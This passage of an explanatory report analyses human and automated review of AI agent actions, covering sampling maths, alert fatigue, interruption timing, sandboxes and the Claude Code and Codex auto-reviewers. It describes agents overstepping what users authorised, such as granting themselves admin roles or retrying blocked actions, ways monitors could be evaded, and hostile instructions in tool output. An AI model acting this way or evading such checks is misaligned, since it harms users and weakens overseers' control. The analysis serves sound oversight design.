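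Clustering can also help engineers repair the rules that produce noisy alerts. HDBSCAN groups the alerts, a language model proposes changes to the rules behind them, and engineers accept or reject each change. Across the four services, engineers accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules but only 29% of proposals to combine rules for similar alerts. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the risk of generalising too far. The acceptance rates don't prove that the changes were right.

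None of these systems grouped the actions of AI agents, where a mistake would have different consequences. Mislabelling a group of alerts can leave an attack unnoticed, whereas approving the wrong group of proposals carries out all of them, possibly within seconds.

### What a sample can prove about a group

A reviewer who doesn't want to read all 200 deletions might read ten at random and approve the rest if those look harmless. If a group of $N$ proposals contains $K$ harmful ones, a random sample of $n$ misses them all with probability

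$$P(\text{miss all}) = \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the number of samples that contain only harmless proposals, divided by the number of all possible samples. With 2 harmful proposals among 200, a sample of ten misses both with probability (190 × 189)/(200 × 199), or 90%. For a group of 200, the formula gives:

| Harmful proposals | Chance that ten samples miss them all | Samples needed to find one 95% of the time |
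|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 190 |
| 2 | 90% | 155 |
| 10 | 59% | 51 |
| 20 | 34% | 27 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 5 |

At the running example's base rate of 1%, a group of 200 contains 2 harmful proposals on average, so a sample of ten will usually contain no harmful proposals even when the group does. If all ten are harmless, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 51 of the 200 are harmful. Sampling can therefore show that most of a group is what it seems to be, but it is unlikely to reveal rare exceptions.

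The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful proposal in the sample. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, the chance of finding nothing wrong when 20 are harmful rises from 34% to 43%.

In the DeepCASE data, van Ede and colleagues found more than one risk level in 238 of the 1,642 groups, and these mixed groups held about a third of all grouped events. Most of the mixtures were mild, such as low risk with medium. The researchers proposed labelling each group by the highest risk found in a sample from it, and calculated that ten samples would handle a mixed group correctly 84.5% of the time on average. Reaching 95% took 95 samples, and reaching 99% took 262. For all groups together, they give a figure of 97.8% with ten samples, but this counts every group equally, and the mixed groups were on average almost three times as large as the others.

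Whether a small sample is enough depends on how much damage the exceptions do. Suppose each of the 2 harmful deletions does 2,000 minutes of damage. Reading all 200 proposals takes 800 minutes and, with a catch rate of 80%, prevents 3,200 minutes of damage on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. If somebody always notices a wrong deletion and can restore the files in 30 minutes, the 2 mistakes take only 60 minutes to fix, and approving the whole group after a quick look is the better choice. A single approval therefore suits groups whose proposals are uniform and easy to reverse.

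Software can often check every member of a group for a specific dangerous difference. For the log files, it could confirm that all 200 paths lie in the log folder, that no program has the files open and that each has a backup. Such a check finds one exception among 200 members as easily as among 20, but only if somebody anticipated that kind of exception. The reviewer can then use the sample to look for problems that nobody anticipated. Sampling some members from the edge of the group, or from those with the highest risk scores, would also make rare harm easier to find if harmful members tend to be unusual.

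An attacker who knows how the software measures similarity could write a harmful command that falls in the middle of a large harmless group, so that it does not look unusual. Ndichu and colleagues note a related theoretical weakness in DeepCASE, where an attacker could add events to change how the system interprets an attack.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users of coding agents most often see proposals grouped as a plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. A plan's greater length could explain a gap this large even if users scrutinize plans no more closely.

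Suppose users object to each step in a plan 3% of the time, the same rate at which they reject single requests, and reject the whole plan if they object to any step. They would then reject a plan with $k$ independent steps at a rate of $1 - 0.97^k$, which is 39% for 16 steps. This is only a rough illustration, because real plans don't consist of 16 independent commands.

A rejection can also mean different things. *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, describes three ways to approve a finished plan and an option to keep planning, which sends feedback to the agent for another round. If Anthropic counts choosing to keep planning as a rejection, part of the 39% comes from users improving a plan they broadly like. Users may also plan mainly when a task is difficult or when they already expect to have opinions about it, so the plans and the single requests probably come from different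 kinds of work.

Neither rate measures whether people notice danger. A better test would put the same harmful action in a plan for half the participants and in a separate prompt for the other half, then compare how often each group caught it. People might catch more in plans because plans show the purpose of a series of actions, but a wrong folder name could be easy to miss on a long page, or might not appear until the agent writes the command.

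### Batches of denied claims at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna is a disputed example of deciding people's cases in groups. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software called PxDx flagged medical claims in which the company's policy did not cover the procedure for the stated diagnosis. Company doctors then reportedly signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the report, internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

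Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it used the software to check the codes for common, low-cost procedures against published coverage policies, and that this helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. A patient whose claim is denied can still receive the bill.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that a doctor should have judged each insurance claim individually. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed. That ruling concerned whether the allegations were sufficient for a lawsuit, not whether they were true.

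The average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show whether the doctors were careless, because a doctor who spent a full minute on a policy question and applied the answer to 50 identical claims would have the same average. The more important question is whether the claims shared the facts that decided them. If the only question was whether the policy ever covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, one answer could settle the whole batch. But if the question was whether a particular patient needed the test, the answer might depend on a medical history that the software did not use to form the batch, and the doctor could not learn that history from the codes, however long they studied them.

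The denials were also harder to reverse than they may have looked. An insurer can overturn a wrong denial on appeal, but the patient has to realise that the decision may be wrong and take the trouble to challenge it. Patients who pay the bill instead leave no sign that the batch contained a mistake.

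## Choosing when and how to notify the reviewer

A threshold determines which proposals a person should see, but not whether that person should stop other work to look at them now. Approval software often makes both decisions by showing a prompt as soon as a proposal crosses the threshold. This suits someone who reviews full time, but it can needlessly interrupt a programmer or a doctor, because many proposals could wait half an hour with almost no harm.

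### The cost of waiting and the cost of interrupting

The standard rule comes from research on email alerts at Microsoft. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel proposed that software should interrupt when the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. The wait has an end, since people check their messages sooner or later without prompting. If each minute of delay costs $r$, the next natural break is $T$ minutes away and an interruption costs $C$, the software should interrupt if

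$$rT > C$$

Suppose an interruption loses the reviewer 5 minutes of work and their next break is 12 minutes away. If each minute of delay is as harmful as losing 0.5 minutes of work, waiting for the break is as harmful as losing 6 minutes, so the software should interrupt. If each minute of delay is as harmful as losing 0.1 minutes, waiting is as harmful as losing 1.2 minutes, so the proposal should wait for the break. Interrupting and waiting are equally harmful when each minute of delay is as harmful as losing about 0.42 minutes of work.

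Software has to estimate all three quantities. Horvitz and colleagues inferred what a user was probably doing from their calendar, active program, mouse and keyboard activity, and office sounds. They then averaged the disruption an interruption would cause across the possible activities, weighting each by its probability. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the reviewer is concentrating (disruption 5) and a 30% chance that they are free (disruption 0), the expected disruption is 3.5.

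At an approval gate, the harm from a delayed review depends on what happens in the meantime. If the agent waits for an answer, the harm is mostly that the agent sits idle and any work that depends on it is held up. If the action goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, any damage it does accumulates until the reviewer looks.

Several minor proposals can also justify an interruption together. If delaying each of ten proposals does 0.1 units of harm a minute, the 12-minute wait would do 12 units in total, so one combined alert is worthwhile even if the extra reading raises the harm of interrupting from 5 units to 8. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the benefits this way overstates them when the messages concern the same matter.

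### Waiting for a break, up to a limit

*Bounded deferral* holds an alert until the person is free, but no longer than a set limit. To examine how long people would have to wait, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three days. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. The researchers also compared a week of two employees' incoming email with the times when each was busy. Immediate alerts would have interrupted one of them 20 times and the other 80 times. With a 4-minute limit, the numbers would have fallen to 4 and 0.

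These results were calculated from logs, so nobody experienced the delayed alerts. The employees had also defined "busy" with simple rules based on the active program and nearby conversation. A programmer who glances at another window may count as free while still thinking about a problem. When two people instead labelled video recordings of their own work, a manager's busiest spells lasted 21 seconds on average, and a software developer's lasted 202 seconds.

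*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* finds the best limit by comparing the cost of waiting another moment with the possible saving. If breaks come at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute, waiting one more minute has about a $\lambda$ chance of avoiding the interruption. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while the cost of delay per minute is below $\lambda C$, where $C$ is the cost of an interruption. With a break every 12 minutes on average and an interruption cost of 5, this threshold is again 0.42.

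Under these assumptions, if every minute of delay does the same harm, the software should either interrupt at once or wait for the reviewer's next break, however long that takes. A limit on the wait becomes useful when the harm per minute rises. For example, an agent may ask to publish a corrected price list 20 minutes before a shop opens. If delay does 0.1 units of harm a minute until the shop opens and 1 unit a minute afterwards, the software should wait up to 20 minutes for a break and then interrupt. The reviewer has an 81% chance of taking a break before then. In practice, a limit also protects against a wrong estimate of urgency.

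### Digests, severity tiers and repeated alerts

A scheduled digest collects proposals and delivers them at fixed times. It mainly saves resumption lag, the time people need to return to their own work after each interruption. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, note that research on interruptions usually treats this lag as their main harm, and that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints in a task.

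Suppose the 84 daily proposals from the running example go to someone who also has other work and loses 5 minutes to each interruption. Separate alerts would take up 420 minutes, more than the 336 minutes spent on the reviews themselves. Twelve digests of seven proposals would take up only 60 minutes, if a digest is no more disruptive than a single alert. But with a digest every 40 minutes, a proposal waits 20 minutes on average before the reviewer is notified. If every agent stops while it waits, the 84 delays add up to 1,680 minutes of idle time. The digests save 360 minutes of the reviewer's time, so they are worthwhile only if a minute of the reviewer's time is worth more than about 4.7 minutes of an agent's time.

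When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers switch off email notifications for a week, some opened their email more often and others less often. Only about a quarter of notifications had led to an immediate switch to email, and participants valued the rest for keeping them informed. Replacing alerts with a digest could lead some reviewers to interrupt their own work to check for new proposals.

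With severity tiers, an urgent proposal might interrupt the reviewer at once, an ordinary one might wait for a break, up to a time limit, and a minor one might go into the next digest. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani built such a tool for email, with separate limits for three levels of urgency and a forecast of how many interruptions each would cause per hour.

Their classifier put a small percentage of messages in the wrong tier, and these mistakes can be expensive. If a request to stop a runaway computing job goes into a digest and each minute of delay costs 10, the average 20-minute wait costs 200, which cancels the benefit of avoiding 40 interruptions. The software should keep reassessing proposals while they wait and move one out of the digest if the cost of delaying it starts to rise.

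Even after duplicates are merged, software can repeat an alert that the reviewer has postponed. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians saved no time by postponing an alert instead of completing it, partly because the alert came back. The paper suggests longer gaps between alerts or a maximum of two or three per visit, but advises against removing interruptive alerts altogether, because clinicians responded to them much more than to passive reminders.

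Earlier outcomes can also help identify needless alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for allergy warnings about drugs that the patient has already taken without trouble. An approval system could similarly suppress a repeated question if it checks that the circumstances haven't changed.

### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have the longest record of what happens when software interrupts people too often. Prescribing systems show an alert when an order looks dangerous, and the clinician can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to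 95.7%.

Many of these overrides were correct, but it is hard to say how many. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides were inappropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) covered more kinds of alert in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Because these ranges are so wide, an average would be a poor guide to any particular hospital.

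*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Its reviewers considered 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Low precision explains much of the overriding. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts, so precision across the whole system was probably higher. Alerts that depend on facts about the individual patient can do much better. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned clinicians that a patient's genes affected how the body processes certain painkillers, and clinicians accepted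 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%.

An alert can be useful even if clinicians override it most of the time. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, clinicians followed 22.1% of suggestions to add a missing diagnosis to a patient's record, compared with 2.3% added without the alert. An alert about headache treatment had a similar dismissal rate, 83%, in *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches*, but did not improve patients' headaches. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that some doctors override an alert and act on it later, for example by ordering an ECG.

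It is less clear whether drug alerts help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies and better outcomes in 7 of the 10 that measured them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. Bell and colleagues counted favourable studies of many kinds of alert, so the pooled result seems the better guide to interaction alerts. It is still imprecise, since the odds of harm could plausibly have fallen by as much as 44% or risen by as much as 34%.

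Removing low-value alerts seems fairly safe, but may not restore attention to the remaining ones. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that removed two types of alert, which together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One marked powerful drugs, and the other warned that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment. Prescriptions of powerful drugs then declined slightly, while the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. The hospital observed no harm to patients.

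Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully. In their survey, 55% of the prescribers who responded said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. When administrators of one outpatient records system disabled the least severe drug-interaction alerts, the total number of alerts fell by half, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) found that the most successful remedy was to send different alerts to prescribers and pharmacists.

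Hospitals may keep poor alerts because they don't measure whether the alerts help. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their hospital counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed, whether or not clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. The hospital changed or retired few alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in research. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, only one defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

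### The cry-wolf effect

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to alarms as the share of false alarms rises. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

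Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, but one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. The weaker checker in the running example flags 108 proposals a day, 9 of them harmful. A reviewer who took a random 9 flags seriously would catch fewer than one harmful proposal a day on average. Nobody tested the students at such low precision, though, and a reviewer who reads the proposals can do better than choose at random.

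Air traffic controllers seem to have avoided the effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 497 alerts about aircraft on course to pass too close together. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves. A reviewer who hears of a proposal only through the alert cannot check independently in this way. The controllers' alerts were also far more precise than most of the security and drug alerts described so far.

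Precision doesn't always predict the response in experiments either. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings that produced false alarms, even in the more reliable of two conditions. The cry-wolf effect is therefore a risk, but no formula gives the precision at which a reviewer will stop responding.

False alarms and misses also damage trust in different ways. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. A designer who raises the threshold to restore compliance will cause more misses, which the reviewer may not discover until much later.

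### How AI agents decide when to ask

Many agents ask for help only when they can't continue. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that most ran a task to the end, while some paused if they lacked something such as a password or payment details. In interviews, seven of eight users disliked checking only at the end. If the result was wrong, they had to go back through the steps to find the first error, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it.

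Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise the total expected time. Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps and may contain one error at a random point. If there is an error, about 15 minutes of work are wasted on average with a single check at the end, and about 5 with a check after every 10 steps. If the two extra checks take a minute each, they add 2 minutes and save 10 when there is an error, so they are worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds 20%.

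In an experiment with 48 people, the intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. The experiment did not compare the model's timing with evenly spaced checks, so more frequent checking alone may explain much of the gain. The participants' task was to monitor the agent, so the result probably leaves out the disruption of pulling people away from other work. As agents make fewer mistakes, intermediate checks will save time less often, but a check before an irreversible action can still prevent damage.

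Other systems try to judge the right moment from the person or the conversation. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), language models had trouble deciding when to contribute to group chats and tended to speak too early. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested an assistant that used sensors to decide when to offer help, and participants generally did not find it disruptive. But the certainty they required before accepting help ranged from 50% to 100%, so one setting is unlikely to suit everyone. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) describes a common compromise in which the system chooses the moment within limits the user sets.

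Too few notifications leave agents idle. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, and 10 of them often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake. Eleven sometimes switched to another task, and one reported missing the end of a run "all the time". If an idle agent causes a loss of 0.1 a minute, the interruption rule lets it wait for a break 12 minutes away. If five other agents depend on its answer and each causes the same loss, the delay causes a total loss of 7.2, and the software should interrupt. An agent therefore needs to report both its question and what work is waiting for the answer.

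Pu and colleagues also built a side panel that displays the agent's decisions and suggests ideas while the user waits. In a test with 16 people, participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload rose, so a notification that keeps the reviewer involved doesn't necessarily save attention.

### Silence taken for safety

When people switch off an alarm because of false alarms, its silence no longer indicates safety. In April 2016, three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat flooded. According to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*, the crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) describes an oil rig where the general alarm was off for the same reason, which may have added to the deaths in an accident.

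An AI system can give false reassurance even when no one has switched off an alarm. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a language model on 69 cases in which an official weather alert was in force. Without access to the alerts, the model described calm conditions or no immediate threat in 26 of its answers, though it never explicitly denied that an alert existed. With access, it gave no false reassurance in any of the 69 cases, so the missing information caused the problem.

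An empty approval queue is ambiguous in the same way. The agents may have proposed nothing that needed review, or the checker may have crashed or the notifications stopped arriving. A digest can distinguish these cases if it arrives on schedule even when it is empty, and lists when the checker last ran and how many proposals it screened. The reviewer can then notice a missing digest or a count of zero. But people can easily stop reading a digest that reports no problems every day, so it seems safer to have separate software interrupt the reviewer when one fails to arrive.

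## Delegating approvals to rules, automated reviewers and other people

Better timing makes reviews less disruptive, but the same person still has to do all of them. A principal can also appoint a *delegate*, which is a rule, an automated reviewer or another person that approves proposals in the principal's place. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt creates one, and so does asking a colleague to cover the queue for a week.

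*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. A principal can give software authority, meaning permission to decide, by changing one setting. But software can't be accountable, because accountability means having to explain a bad outcome and make up for it. If an automated reviewer lets an agent delete a customer's files, the company is still accountable to the customer.

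| Delegate | What it can decide | What returns to the principal | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Every proposal that matches a pattern | Whatever doesn't match | Whoever wrote the rule, and the principal |
| Isolated environment | Nothing, but it limits what the agent can reach | Requests to go outside | Whoever set the limits, and the principal |
| Automated reviewer | Each proposal, judged in context | Repeated blocks | The principal, and the vendor as far as contract or law provides |
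| Model of the principal's past choices | Proposals similar to earlier ones | Cases where its confidence is low | The principal, who never saw the proposal |
| Another person | Whatever the principal hands over | Cases beyond that person's authority | That person to the principal, and the principal to everyone else |

The last column describes ordinary practice. The legal position depends on the country and the contract.

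### Standing rules and isolated environments

A standing rule is predictable and takes little effort to apply, but it can express only part of what people want. Many programmers write security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a plain text file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. These instructions influence the model but don't force it to comply, whereas a deny rule in the settings stops the command. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates what share of these instructions a built-in control could enforce. A classifier put the share at 16.6%, but human annotators agreed with only 35% of its matches in a sample, so the true share is probably about 6%.

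The classifier tended to count any instruction that named a command or file, even if no rule could express the whole condition. For example, "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission rules don't inspect. Other instructions depend on the state of the system or the purpose of an action.

People who find narrow rules too limited may write very broad ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command that began with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off. Users who write such rules give the agent almost all their authority but remain responsible for everything it does.

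An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, limits the damage an agent can do instead of judging each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code that restricts which files an agent can change and which servers it can contact. Both restrictions are necessary because without the network limit, an agent could send private keys to a stranger, and without the file limit, it could change system files and escape the sandbox. Commands run freely inside these limits, and the user is asked for approval only when the agent tries to go beyond them.

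In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would leave 160 of the 1,000 daily proposals in the running example, still almost twice the 84 that one person can review carefully.

A sandbox has an advantage over any reviewer, because no argument or misleading description changes what it permits. But it doesn't protect what is inside it, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that even an agent in a sealed virtual machine can damage a folder the user has shared with it. The company uses such a machine for Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, because it doesn't expect them to judge shell commands. Users can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

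Isolation can also make supervision harder. Cowork's agent ran inside a virtual machine, which hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on employees' computers. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Agents often have good reasons to leave a sandbox, for example to download a library or update a shared repository. Auto mode, the setting in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, delegates these decisions to a model. An action can pass at any of three levels:

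1. **Allow-rules.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect the changes later through version control.
3. **The classifier.** Everything else goes here, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model considers the same action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer decides.

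The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. But this also removes useful evidence. If an agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

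In Anthropic's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier saw neither that text nor the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The main test is whether the user authorised the action, and it is not enough that the action relates to the user's goal. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the deletion because the job may belong to somebody else. At Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role granted far more than the user had requested.

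Handing work to a second agent could defeat this test, because the first agent's instructions would look like the user's. The classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, but a problem found then leads only to a warning.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. Approval decisions return to the human after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no human is present, the software ends the run. Auto mode is the usual starting mode, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scripted runs, agents built with Anthropic's development kit and a configuration for US health data start in Manual mode.

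### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can't catch harmful ones the filter missed. It can clear harmless actions, but it can also clear harmful ones by mistake.

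Suppose all 1,000 daily proposals in the running example reached this classifier. The filter alone would flag about 93, of which 9 are harmful. The second stage would reduce the false alarms to about 4 but let about one more harmful proposal through. If a person reviewed the 93 instead, they would exceed the daily limit of 84 and would have to catch 89% of the harmful ones to match the second stage.

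Most blocks could still be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an automated reviewer blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, only about 17% of the blocked actions are harmful. This matters less than it would for a human reviewer, because after a mistaken block the agent usually has to make just one more attempt, which takes none of the user's time.

The miss rate is the less certain figure. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

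In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite its history. Changing the classifier's instructions did not fix this without doing more harm than good.

The limit of three consecutive blocks gives only partial protection. If an agent kept trying variations of a blocked action and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The attempts would probably resemble one another, which should lower that figure, and the agent has instructions not to try such variations.

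By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It had also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This makes consent to the most dangerous actions explicit instead of inferred from a conversation.

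Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode is clearly better than no checks, and probably better than approving commands out of habit, which led testers in the company's experiment to approve most of the dangerous ones.

False alarms alone could explain the block rate that Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a block. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

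### Serious harm in flagged sessions

To estimate how much harm occurs in ordinary use, which error rates on test cases don't measure, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

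Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is some of the most relevant evidence about automated approval, because it concerns real work and real damage. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 of them (6.3%) contain serious harm. If auto mode led to the same 63 harmful sessions but the systems flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag blocked attempts, its share would be 2.4%, and it would look safer even though it had prevented no serious harm.

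The users also differed, because auto mode was not yet the default and those using it had chosen to. They may have been more skilled or had safer tasks. All the users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic gives no session counts, and a model's ratings can be wrong in ways that favour one group. The result makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval in practice, but it doesn't show that switching a particular user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

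### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access, can usually write only to the current workspace, and asks for approval when it needs more. These requests go to the user by default, but the user can have them sent to a separate reviewer agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and the list of actions that need approval stay the same.

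Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Users therefore had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. The sandbox had already removed the need for review in 93% of cases, so OpenAI advises people with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits first.

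In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. This figure measures agreement with people who may have been clicking by reflex, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%. It denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 83% for auto mode, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions and neither company tested its reviewer on the other's cases.

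The two reviewers also receive different evidence. Codex's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from. But it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to influence it. Anthropic's tests favoured leaving this material out, but they used a different model and different instructions, so they don't show which design is better for Codex.

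OpenAI's system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, whereas auto mode's limit of 20 denials applies to the whole session. False alarms alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Counting only recent reviews avoids stopping a very long run because of occasional false alarms, but could let an agent overreach indefinitely if it did so rarely enough.

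A user who disagrees with a denial can authorise one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then takes the user's consent into account, but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. An organisation can also set a policy that takes precedence over the user's. The organisation is then the principal, and the user has only the authority it allows them.

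OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Like auto mode, the reviewer therefore has to judge what the user has authorised as well as how dangerous an action is. It never checks harmful actions that Codex can take inside the sandbox. In tests with deliberate attacks, both companies' reviewers stopped most attempts but let some dangerous actions through, and neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety.

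### Predicting what the principal would choose

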